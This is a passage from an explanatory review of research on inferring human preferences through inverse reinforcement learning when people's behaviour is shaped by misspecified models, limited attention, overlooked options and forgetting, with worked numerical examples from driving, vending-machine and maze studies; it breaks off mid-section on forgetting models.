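H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the observer is certain, and about 1.39 when four candidates are equally likely. Suppose someone can take a biscuit or leave it, and the biscuit is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 to them. A rational person takes it in all four cases, so the observer learns nothing and the mutual information is zero. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time, depending on its value. An observer who knows how often the person takes it can work out the value exactly, so the mutual information is the full 1.39. Chan and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large, since with more possible values there is more to learn from the Boltzmann-rational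 person and still nothing to learn from the rational one.

In practice, the observer has to estimate percentages from individual choices, and telling 95% from 98% takes a couple of hundred of them. To infer the strength of a preference from errors, the observer also has to know β, which describes how error-prone the person is. A person who takes the biscuit 88% of the time might value it at 2 with β = 1, or at 1 with β = 2.

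The same effect appears in a driving simulation. A driver wants to merge into a lane where two cars are moving at two-thirds of the driver's preferred speed. An observer tries to infer which of four possible strengths describes the driver's desire to keep that speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars at all four strengths. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but leaves the road to overtake the front car if it matters a lot. Out of a possible 1.39 nats of information, the observer gains 0.70 from the three-step driver, 0.56 from the five-step driver and 0.004 from the seven-step driver.

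A second, approximate algorithm gave a similar result, though Chan and colleagues started its search at the true answer to keep it from getting stuck elsewhere. In both tests the observer knew exactly how far ahead the driver planned. The result therefore concerns what an observer with an excellent model could learn from biased behaviour. Biased people's preferences may not be easier to infer with the models researchers have now.

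*Showing versus Doing* (2026), which reports work dating from 2016, provides some related evidence from real people. It compared people who were simply doing a task with people who were trying to show someone else the goal. The people who were showing changed their behaviour to signal the goal, and standard IRL algorithms learned more from them, even though those algorithms assume that the person is only doing the task. But these people were trying to be understood, unlike a short-sighted driver, whose behaviour is informative by accident.

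### Is a nearly correct model good enough?

Chan and colleagues mostly studied large errors, such as treating a short-sighted person as far-sighted. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the behaviour model guarantees a small error in the inferred reward. They measure the error in the model by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the person's true policy π* with the observer's version π̂:

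KL(π* ‖ π̂) = Σ π*(a) ln [π*(a) / π̂(a)]

The sum runs over actions. If someone orders tea 80% of the time and coffee 20%, a model that predicts 70% and 30% has a divergence of about 0.03, and one that predicts 50% for each has a divergence of about 0.19. The divergence is zero for a perfect model and infinite for a model that gives zero probability to something the person does.

Their Theorem 2 shows that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose reward the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

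A heating dial that runs from 0 for cold to 1 for hot shows how this can happen. Suppose a person likes a cold room but is oddly drawn to a tiny range of settings at the very top of the dial. The quirk covers so little of the dial that it hardly changes the policy, so the KL divergence is tiny. But if the only observed setting falls in that range, the observer concludes that the person likes heat. The proof places such a quirk at every action in the data. Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice, which seems right, because people's odd habits don't depend on which actions an observer happens to record.

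Theorem 3 is the good news. Write w* for the numbers that define the true reward function and ŵ for the observer's estimate. Under a condition on the policies,

E‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̂)]

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward. The right side averages the divergence over the states the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on this error.

With unlimited data, the observer picks the reward that makes the behaviour most probable under the model. If the model is nearly right, the true reward fits the behaviour almost as well as the inferred one, with a shortfall of at most the KL divergence. If the fit also worsens steeply away from the inferred reward, the true reward must be close to it. Specifically, if the fit drops by at least (c/2)d² at distance d, then d² is at most 2/c times the KL divergence.

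Strong log-concavity guarantees the steep drop. It requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a reward parameter, to bend downwards everywhere by at least c. The curve can have only one peak and no straight stretches. This rules out an action that becomes less likely as the parameter rises and then more likely again.

Ordinary behaviour can break this condition. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. An observer who sees the person go up must choose between two separate ranges, and a small error in the model could lead the observer to choose the wrong one. This could happen even though the person is close to optimal and has no unusual bias.

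The bound also depends on the constant c. For a Boltzmann choice between two drinks, the curvature is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of ordering tea. With β = 1, this is about 0.20 when p is 73% and 0.05 when p is 95%, so the bound is about four times looser for the more one-sided choices. This fits the biscuit example, where someone who always makes the same choice reveals little about how much they value what they choose.

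For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence itself:

KL ≤ 2AM / [(1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*)] × |γ̂ − γ*|

Here A is the number of actions, M is the largest reward, γ* is the person's discount factor and γ̂ is the observer's assumption. In one of the paper's grid tasks, with five actions and a largest reward of 3, the formula allows a divergence of up to 500 when the person's discount factor is 0.97 and the observer assumes 0.98. That limit is too high to be informative, so any reassurance about the effect of a wrong discount factor has to come from the experiments.

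### What the experiments found

Hong and colleagues simulated people walking across three grids, past lava and a smaller reward, towards a goal whose value an observer had to infer. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some of the simulated people underestimated that risk and others discounted the future too steeply, but the observer assumed neither bias. In all three grids, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the person's policy moved further from the one the observer assumed.

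They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position. One group of simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft sideways, and another had not finished learning the game.

The test with human data used recordings of ten people playing a simplified version of the game. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the combined recordings and treated it as the true human policy. The program tended to crash before moving far enough sideways, because the players did not properly account for gravity. The researchers then started with a near-optimal model of the player and gradually mixed in the human policy. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the human share rose.

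This is the most direct evidence that better models of people lead to better inferred rewards, but it is modest. The program combined ten people into one player and had to infer only a position that the researchers already knew. Each better model was also a mixture containing more of the right answer, which is an unusually convenient way for models to improve. A psychologist who adds forgetting to a model but leaves out habit may improve one prediction and worsen another.

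Hong and colleagues conclude that under the condition in Theorem 3, refining the model will steadily improve the inferred reward. The theorem is weaker than that, because it only sets an upper limit on the error. Even as that limit falls, the error can rise from one version of the model to the next, as long as it stays below the limit.

### Which errors are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies exactly which errors the standard behaviour models tolerate when data are unlimited. An observer who assumes that people always act optimally has no protection against any error. One who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer a reward function with the correct optimal policy, provided that the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. For example, the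 inference still works for a diner who usually orders their favourite dish and otherwise orders whatever is at the top of the menu. It fails for the person who forgets restaurant A on 80% of days, because their most frequent choice isn't their favourite.

An assistant that can always carry out the best policy only needs to identify that policy. One that has to settle for second best needs the correct ranking of all policies, and the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates when inferring that ranking is a wrong value of β. The diner who falls back on the top of the menu would mislead an observer using this model, who would infer that the top dish was the diner's second favourite.

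If a person's β is constant, an observer can get it wrong without changing the inferred ranking, because a Boltzmann policy depends only on β multiplied by the reward. An observer who assumes twice the true β, for example, infers rewards half the true size. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about rescaling and, still assuming a constant β, extends the analysis to people who are slightly mistaken about their objective. The inferred reward then carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour would, apart from the usual estimation error. But if someone is careful in the morning and careless at night, an observer who assumes a single β can get the ranking wrong.

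Errors in the discount factor can distort the inferred reward much more. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

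*Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that a small error in the discount factor can distort the inferred preferences, because reward can be moved between the present and the future. Suppose a person can take €1 now, or borrow €910 now and repay €1,000 next year. If they value next year's money at 0.90 of today's, the loan is worth 910 − 900 = €10 to them, so they take it. An observer who assumes 0.91 calculates that the loan is worth nothing and has to find another motive, such as a liking for debt. With a loan about ten times larger, an error of 0.001 would be enough. Skalse and Abate find the result somewhat surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily and can find it hard to determine afterwards.

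The same problem arises if the observer is wrong about what the person thinks their actions will do. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right ends up straight to the right or on either diagonal, each with probability 1/3. The average reward is 1 if every outcome is worth 1, and also if going straight is worth −1 and each diagonal is worth 2. People with these two reward functions behave identically on the slippery floor, but on a dry floor the first wants to go right and the second wants to avoid it. An observer who wrongly believes that the person was planning for a dry floor may infer the wrong reward function.

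### Can both results be right?

Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL is highly sensitive to mild errors, while Hong and colleagues are optimistic. They disagree partly about how to measure the error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters, but Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny for two rewards that rank everything in opposite order. Someone who slightly prefers tea and someone who slightly prefers coffee are close together on Hong and colleagues' measure and as far apart as possible on Skalse and Abate's. Which measure is better depends on the use. Bringing coffee to someone who slightly prefers tea does little harm, but a program that maximizes a reward function could turn a small error in sign into a large mistake.

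The larger difference is which reward functions they allow. Skalse and Abate's proof covers every reward function, including ones with huge gains and losses that almost cancel, like the loan. In Hong's experiments the observer had to infer only one number, such as the value of a goal, and no setting of that number could produce the loan or the diagonal steps. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can remove their negative results. For example, if only one event carries reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

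The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A slightly wrong model of cognition is less dangerous when the observer already knows roughly what sort of thing the person wants. That knowledge is an assumption, and it fails if the true reward function is not among the candidates. An app that estimates how drivers weigh time against tolls is in a fairly good position, unlike an assistant that tries to learn everything a person cares about. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe the practical problem as finding out how much misspecification researchers must remove before the inferences become accurate. Nobody has worked this out for real people. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both teams for the view that inference can be highly brittle, but leaves out the more encouraging results in Hong's paper.

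Another approach is to assume less about how people go wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) learns from several imperfect people, each with a declared limit on how far they fall short of the best possible result. The observer discards any reward function under which someone would have done worse than their limit, and keeps the rest. Forgetting, haste and short planning all count as lost reward, so the observer doesn't need a separate model of each. The difficulty is in setting the limits, since the observer may discard the true reward function if a limit is too strict and can rule out almost none if it is too loose.

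### Options the person never had

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more in it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

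Freedman and colleagues tested this kind of error on simulated people crossing four grids with lava. The person picked the best route from one set of options, while the robot assumed the person had a different set. They measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the true options. Each row of the table summarises 24 randomly generated cases.

| Did the person have the best option? | The robot's error about the options | Mean regret |
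|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added some that the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Added some that the person lacked | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the robot usually lost nothing. The regrets in the first two rows are equal in size and opposite in sign because swapping the person's options with the robot's turns one kind of case into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. The errors still affected the robot's confidence. It tended to be overconfident when it left options out and underconfident when it added them.

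The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst nearly 25. In one example, the person had two routes, both long and crossing lava, and took the slightly less bad one. The robot wrongly assumed that they could have taken shorter routes with less lava, and it left out the worse route that they had actually rejected. It therefore inferred that the person preferred long routes with as much lava as possible.

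Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, since the worst failures occurred when the robot also left some out. That is sensible protection against disasters, but it doesn't help the shopper, because the supermarket robot already assumes too many options and the one it wrongly adds is the best. The fourth row shows this situation, and the robot lost reward there on average. These tests also used random sets of options, whereas people overlook options in patterned ways, for example by favouring whatever catches the eye. A separate test used a more realistic pattern, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that stayed away from the lava and never reached the goal would have suited them better. The robot's false assumption about which routes the person had considered was enough to produce a regret of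 0.67.

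## How does limited attention enter the model?

The robot that misread the peanut shopper assumed the shopper had seen every packet on the shelf. An observer can instead treat what a person notices as unknown and estimate it. Economists do this by giving each option a probability of being noticed. Cognitive scientists who study planning try to predict what a person will notice from what would be useful to notice.

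### Noticing as a probability

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, describe a person who notices each option with a fixed probability and picks the best of those they have noticed. Economists call the options that a person notices the consideration set. If q(a) is the probability of noticing option a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = q(a) × Π (1 − q(b))

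The product runs over every option b on the menu that the person prefers to a. The person chooses a when they notice it and miss every option they prefer to it. If they notice nothing, they leave without choosing.

Suppose a vending machine sells two snacks. A customer notices snack A, on the bottom row, 30% of the time and snack B, at eye level, 90% of the time. The customer prefers A, so they buy it whenever they notice it, which is on 30% of visits. They buy B when they notice B and miss A, which is on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of visits. On the other 7%, they notice neither and walk away. B outsells A by about two to one, and an observer who assumes full attention will conclude that the customer prefers B.

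If A sells out, purchases of B rise to 90%, because the customer now buys B on the days when they would have noticed both and chosen A. If B sells out instead, purchases of A stay at 30%, because the customer was already buying A whenever they noticed it. In this model a worse option never takes sales from a better one, so we can infer that the customer prefers the snack whose sales stay the same when the other sells out.

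The original sales figures couldn't have shown this, because three different customers would all produce them.

| Customer | Buys B when A has sold out | Buys A when B has sold out |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, notices A 30% of the time and B 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Prefers B, notices B 63% of the time and A 81% | 63% | 81% |
| Always notices both and follows the Boltzmann rule | 90% | 81% |

The last row follows because removing an option under the Boltzmann rule doesn't change the ratios between the others. Purchases of A and walk-aways stay in the ratio 30 to 7, so their shares become 81% and 19%.

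The observer can also work out how often the customer notices each snack. If the machine sometimes offers only one, the answer is how often the customer buys it. With three snacks sold in pairs, Manzini and Mariotti show that the walk-aways are enough. Write w(A, B) for the share of visits that end in a walk-away when A and B are on sale. Then

q(A) = 1 − √[w(A, B) × w(A, C) / w(B, C)]

If the customer notices a third snack (C) half the time, the three shares are 7%, 35% and 5%, and the formula gives 30%. The observer has recovered the preference and the cognitive parameters together, without knowing either in advance.

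### What the sold-out snack can't settle

The result assumes that the customer has a stable ranking without ties and always buys the best snack they notice. Noticing one snack must not affect the chance of noticing another, and that chance must be the same whatever else is on sale. The customer must also be able to leave without buying anything. The observer needs reliable purchase frequencies from many menus. The uniqueness theorem assumes choices from every possible menu, which means 1,023 menus for ten products.

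We can infer preferences from the model only because it assumes that attention doesn't depend on the menu. Manzini and Mariotti prove that without this assumption, any ranking fits any set of choice frequencies in which every option has some chance of being chosen. The first row of the table could then come from a customer who prefers B. That customer would notice B 90% of the time when it is alone but 63% beside A, and would notice A 30% of the time when it is alone but 81% beside B. Attention could plausibly depend on the menu, since an eye-catching snack might draw attention to its neighbour. Manzini and Mariotti defend the assumption by citing a study of brand choice that found at best weak correlations between the brands shoppers considered.

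It also matters whether the customer can leave without choosing anything. If a hungry customer keeps looking until they notice something, the same data from two snacks can fit either preference. *Random Attention and Unobserved Reference Alternatives* (Bansal, 2024) studies people who always notice certain options, as the diner in the ten lunches always remembered restaurant B. An observer can identify those options from choices alone, and can recover the whole ranking if the person notices the others independently of one another.

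Even when every assumption about the frequencies holds, they have a second interpretation. The customer may see both snacks every time but be in the mood for A on only 30% of visits. The choices alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but Manzini and Mariotti point out that a mistake by the machine would. If the customer asks for B and the machine drops A, a customer who had overlooked A will be pleased, and one who wasn't in the mood for it will be annoyed.

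Masatlioglu and colleagues make the weaker assumption that removing something a person hadn't noticed doesn't change what else they notice. So if someone chooses x, and removing y changes their choice, they must have noticed y and preferred x to it. In one of their examples, a shopper visits only the first aisle of a supermarket that sells four products. The shopper likes t best, then x, then z, then y. The supermarket never puts x in the first aisle when y is in stock, so the shopper never buys x when y is available, and an observer might conclude that the shopper prefers y to x.

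Observing what the shopper buys as products sell out corrects the mistake. With all four products in stock, the shopper buys z. When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and the shopper buys x. When z sells out as well, t moves in and the shopper buys t. The first change shows that they prefer z to y, and the second that they prefer x to z, so they must prefer x to y. Under the weaker assumption, however, no pattern of sell-outs in this shop would prove that t is the favourite, because removing another product never changes the choice when the shopper is buying t.

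### Using prices instead of menus

Products seldom disappear one at a time, but their prices often change. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows that price changes can also separate attention from preference. Suppose someone's insurance plan renews automatically each year. If they compare every plan, a $100 rise in the price of their own should have the same effect on switching as a $100 cut in the price of every rival. If they ignore the rivals until their own plan becomes bad enough, the rise will have more effect than the cut. Researchers can infer from this difference how often the person pays attention.

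Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested a version of the method on people choosing among ten goods, only some of which were available each time. The method accurately recovered how often each good had been available from the choices alone. It also recovered the preferences that the researchers would have estimated using the availability records. This is good evidence from real people that availability and preferences can be recovered together. But the experimenters decided which goods were missing, so the test doesn't show that ordinary inattention follows the assumed pattern.

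They then studied Medicare Part D, the US public prescription drug insurance programme, in which more than 90% of members stay with their existing plan. Automatically moving members to a cheaper plan might help those who have never looked at the alternatives, but those who stay because changing plans is a burden would lose from the move or opt out of it. The estimates showed that members were highly inattentive, but also that adapting to a new plan was a real burden. Moving everyone to a cheaper plan would bring negligible benefits on average, while moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large ones.

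Gaze records can add evidence about attention, but Abaluck and Adams-Prassl treat them only as a clue to what someone considered, because people can look at an option without considering it.

### Noticing what matters for a plan

Someone planning a route has to notice more than the possible destinations. A wall or a patch of ice isn't an option, but it affects how each option turns out. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan with a simplified picture of the task, called a construal. In their theory of value-guided construal, a person chooses this picture by weighing the quality of the resulting plan against the number of objects in the picture:

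VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

VOR stands for the value of representation. The set of objects in the person's mental picture is c, and |c| is the number of objects in it. The plan π_c is the best one for someone who believes that only those objects exist, and U(π_c) is the utility of following that plan in the real world, where the other objects exist too. For example, someone who plans to pull a coffee table across the room without thinking of the couch behind them may back into it, even though the plan would work perfectly if the couch weren't there.

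People don't always find the best picture, so Ho and colleagues give each one a probability:

P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c) / α)

The cognitive parameter α sets how closely the person's choice of picture follows its value. Suppose each step across a room and each object pictured lowers a picture's value by 1. A person who pictures no furniture takes 20 steps, while one who pictures the table takes 12, with or without a lamp in the picture. The three pictures are worth −20, −13 and −14, so the best one includes only the table. At α = 0.1, the value Ho and colleagues used for their main predictions, this picture is about 22,000 times as likely as the one with both objects. At α = 1, it is only 2.7 times as likely. Adding the probabilities of all the pictures that contain the lamp gives the probability that the person has the lamp in mind.

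### What people remember from a maze

Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes that participants could see in full, so they could have noticed every obstacle. In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot to a goal through twelve mazes. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with seven obstacles and the same cross of walls in the middle. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. The theory predicted which of the 84 obstacles people would probably picture and which they probably wouldn't. The average ratings divided the obstacles in a similar way, and the match was much closer than chance would produce.

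People's ratings of their own awareness are indirect evidence, so another experiment tested memory. Its four mazes included obstacles that mattered for choosing a route but lay far from the best route. The obstacles disappeared at the first step, so the 78 participants had to plan in advance. Afterwards, they saw two possible positions for an obstacle and chose which was real. The theory predicted their accuracy and confidence. In another version, each obstacle was hidden until people moved the mouse over it, and the theory also predicted which obstacles they examined.

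People might remember an obstacle because it caught their eye or because they passed it. Ho and colleagues therefore showed the same patterns to 88 people who were doing an unrelated task, and had another 80 follow a trail along earlier participants' routes. Value-guided construal still helped predict the planners' memory after the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered. The researchers also compared it with ten other predictors, including distance from the route and the number of times a standard search program ran into each obstacle. On all nine measures, leaving out value-guided construal worsened the predictions the most or second most.

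These experiments show that people tend to picture what is useful, but not how they work out what is useful. To calculate exactly how useful an object is, a person would have to plan both with and without it, which takes more effort than picturing everything. Ho and colleagues say that their calculation isn't meant to describe the mental process. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a process that avoids this difficulty. A person imagines moving along a promising path, adds an obstacle to the picture only when the path runs into it, and then plans again from there. Obstacles that have not mattered for a while fade from memory.

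Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data to compare their just-in-time model with value-guided construal. The two models did about equally well on the memory experiment, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 respectively, but the just-in-time model did better on the two experiments with hidden obstacles (0.88 against 0.65, and 0.95 against 0.74). Chen and colleagues then designed a task for which the models make different predictions. Participants predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling past a set of obstacles, and later had to remember where the obstacles were. Some obstacles would deflect the ball without changing which bucket it landed in. Value-guided construal predicts that people will leave these out, but participants remembered them well. Its predictions had a correlation of −0.65 with participants' memory, compared with 0.84 for the just-in-time model.

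The difference matters for inferring preferences. Someone who adds obstacles to their mental map one at a time may commit to a path before finding out that it is a long way round. An observer who assumes value-guided construal would expect this person to have foreseen the important obstacles, and so might infer that the person took the long route because they like the scenery.

### Inferring what a driver overlooks

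Usefulness is not the only influence on attention. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reports that the spatial properties of visual attention also affect how people plan. Experience probably matters too. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, suggest that someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look for ice by habit, while someone from southern California may tend to overlook it. They add a bias term to the probability of each picture:

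P(C | s, λ) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + Σ λᵢ φᵢ(s, C))

Here C is the set of objects the driver pictures in situation s, and φᵢ is the number of objects of type i (patches of ice, for example) in C. The weight λᵢ is a cognitive parameter. If it is positive, the driver tends to notice objects of type i even when they are irrelevant, and if it is negative, the driver tends to ignore them even when they matter.

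The observer sees the driver's route ζ but not the picture behind it, and therefore adds up the probability of the route over all possible pictures:

P(ζ | λ) = Σ P(ζ | C) × P(C | s₁, λ)

The sum runs over C, and s₁ is the situation at the start. The observer of the ten lunches used the same kind of averaging for memory. Suppose a driver goes straight over an icy patch 10% of the time if they have noticed it and 80% of the time if they haven't. If their bias gives them a 30% chance of noticing the ice, the probability that they drive over it is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59. If their bias gives them a 90% chance, the probability is 0.17. One drive over the ice therefore favours the first bias by about 3.5 to 1. Banerjee and colleagues choose the weights that make all the observed routes most probable.

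They first tried this in DrivingWorld, a small grid on which a simulated driver earns 100 points for reaching a goal. The driver loses 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty but makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. The researchers created 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. They recorded 125 trips by each driver, five in each of 25 layouts. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars.

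This is because a driver who misses a parked car directly in the way loses 100 points in the crash and the 100 points at the goal. Noticing the car is worth about 200 points, less 1 for the extra object in the picture. A weight of −50 or 50 changes the total to about 150 or 250, but the driver still notices the car almost every time. Noticing a cone is worth less than 10 points, so a moderate bias can change what the driver does. Parked cars reveal the bias mainly when a crash is possible but unlikely, for example after a slip on the ice.

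In this model, a bias too weak to show up in behaviour is also too weak to cause many crashes. That is reassuring only if real drivers pay more attention when the stakes are higher, but a driver can fail to see a cyclist because they haven't yet realised that anything is at stake.

### A taste for ice does not imitate inattention

An observer who ignores attention could try to explain the driving by adding a reward. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice. They gave standard IRL the true rewards for cones, parked cars and the goal, and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, along with the driver's randomness and discount factor. The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two icy patches between cones about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed mainly the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

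One likely reason is that a driver who enjoys ice still knows it is slippery and plans for a possible slip, while a driver who hasn't noticed the ice plans as if the road were dry. The researchers picked this layout to show that the failure can happen, so the result doesn't measure how common it is. They also allowed only a few kinds of bonus. A separate reward for every move in every position could imitate the driver much more closely, as in the greedy reading of the restaurant sign, but it would be of little use on a new road.

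### Twelve minutes of simulated driving

For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues chose ten traffic scenes from recordings published by the driverless-car company Waymo. In each scene, the driver had to merge, give way or change lanes. A trained program drove one car, and the others followed their recorded paths. The program could see only one other vehicle on each trip. Three weights influenced which vehicle it saw, based on the vehicle's direction from the driver, its heading and whether it was approaching.

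The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different weights and recorded 80 nine-second trips by each, or 12 minutes of driving per driver. The method reliably recovered all three weights. In a separate check using 1.5 to 75 minutes of data, the error levelled off at about 12 minutes.

The DrivingWorld and Waymo recovery tests both placed simulated drivers in real traffic scenes. The observer knew the drivers' rewards and the rule they used to decide what to notice. The tests therefore show that an observer can recover a cognitive limit when the preferences are known and the model is correct, but not that an observer could learn what a driver wants in this way. Each simulated driver also kept the same picture of the scene for a whole trip, whereas a person who misses a car at first may see it a second later.

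### Inferring the picture and the preference together

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the rewards are known. They imagine Alice, who wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, she goes to the fast-food restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

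The observer's hypotheses are now pairs. Each combines a reward function R with T̃, the person's own idea of what their actions will do:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Rane and colleagues also use a result by Viano and colleagues (2021) to set an upper limit on how much reward an observer could lose by ignoring T̃. The limit rises as T̃ becomes less accurate, and rises steeply as γ approaches 1. It is often too high to be informative. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit for overlooking a single open door is 180, but the total discounted rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 20.

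Their simulations give more direct evidence. Each of the three grids had a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks in the way. Some blocks contained light blue notches that a person could walk through. In the hardest case, the simulated person preferred pink but treated every block as solid, and reached the pink goal in only one grid. Standard IRL inferred with confidence that this person preferred yellow. The joint model correctly inferred that the person preferred pink and didn't understand the notches.

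The reasoning is similar to that for the vending machine. In two of the grids, a person who treats the blocks as solid can't see any way to reach pink, so their trips to yellow are weak evidence of their taste. Their trip in the third grid is informative because they could reach pink there without using a notch. If the observer had seen only the other two grids, a preference for yellow would have explained the trips just as well.

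Rane and colleagues also asked 100 people to watch the same routes and judge whether each walker preferred pink and knew about the notches. In the hardest case, 70% correctly said the walker preferred pink. In the other three, 98% or 99% identified the preference. The average judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint model and 0.76 with standard IRL, although each figure comes from only four cases. The 70% result is more persuasive, because standard IRL confidently inferred the opposite. That result shows that most people allow for what someone else may have missed, at least when a question about the notches prompts them to think of it.

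The joint model succeeded with a short list of possibilities. Rane and colleagues knew in advance that the notches were the features a person might miss, and they acknowledge that a real setting has countless others. A longer list would also make it harder to choose the prior P(R, T̃). The simplest choice treats what people want and what they notice as independent, but value-guided construal implies that they are linked, just as taste and forgetting can be. For example, someone who dislikes pastries has little reason to look for a way into the courtyard.

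## How can forgetting be modelled and inferred from what someone does?

Noticing something helps a person only while they remember it. Someone may find the unlocked building that leads to the bakery on Monday and forget about it by Friday. An observer who saw Monday's discovery may then misread Friday's trip to the fast-food restaurant as a change of taste. Zhu and colleagues offer a general model of such forgetting. They note that the few earlier models with limited memory each covered a single activity, such as typing on a touchscreen.

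### Beliefs built from a fading record

The person in this model acts sensibly on a mistaken belief, like the searcher with the misplaced phone. A memory process corrupts their record of what they have seen and done, at a rate set by θ, and they infer what is probably true from that record. All their mistakes come from faulty memories, apart from some Boltzmann noise in the choice of action.

Zhu and colleagues tested this in a T-shaped maze, a classic test of working memory. A simulated person starts in a hallway and sees only the squares around them. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball or key, and the same object marks the correct one of two arms at the top. Reaching the correct arm earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), so someone who arrives halfway through the allowed time earns 0.55. The wrong arm earns nothing. At every step, the person forgets each stored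 sighting of the object with probability θ.

A person with perfect memory can update their belief one step at a time, as in any POMDP:

b(s) ∝ P(o | s) Σ P(s | s′, a) b′(s′)

Here b′ is the previous belief, a is the last action and o is the new observation. The previous belief already summarises everything the person has seen, so they don't need the history to update it. This shortcut fails when the person forgets. For example, they might see a ball, become certain that it marks the correct arm, and lose the memory two steps later. The one-step update would combine their old certainty with a view of an empty hallway and leave them certain, although someone who has forgotten the ball is back at 50/50.

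Zhu and colleagues therefore recompute the belief at every step from the whole history, as the person remembers it at that moment:

b̃(s) = P(s | õ₁, …, õₜ, ã₁, …, ãₜ₋₁)

The tildes mark remembered observations and actions, which may differ from the real ones. When the person forgets an early sighting, their belief changes retroactively, even if they have learned nothing new.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which finds good behaviour by trial and error, to compute a policy for each of eleven forgetting rates from 0 to 1, and the resulting behaviour changed with the rate.

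| Forgetting rate θ | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the correct arm |
| 0.4 | Looks at the object several times before leaving |
| 0.7 | Looks, forgets before the turn and goes back to check |
| 1 | Skips the room and picks an arm at random |

The extra looks at θ = 0.4 make it more likely that at least one sighting is remembered. A single sighting survives four rounds of decay with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13%, but the chance that at least one of three sightings of that age survives is about 34%. At θ = 1, looking takes time and nothing seen is remembered, so the best policy is to guess.

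An observer who assumes perfect memory would think the person still knows what is in the room, and so would have no good explanation for the trip back at θ = 0.7. The observer would have to conclude that the person likes the room or moves about erratically.

Each of these policies is the best one for its forgetting rate, so the simulated people behave as if they know exactly how forgetful they are. A real person who overrates their memory might look once, forget the object and guess.

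### Learning from a single action

The observer sees the same things as the person and watches what they do, but knows neither θ nor what the person currently remembers. Write h̃ for the remembered history. After each action, the observer updates both unknowns together:

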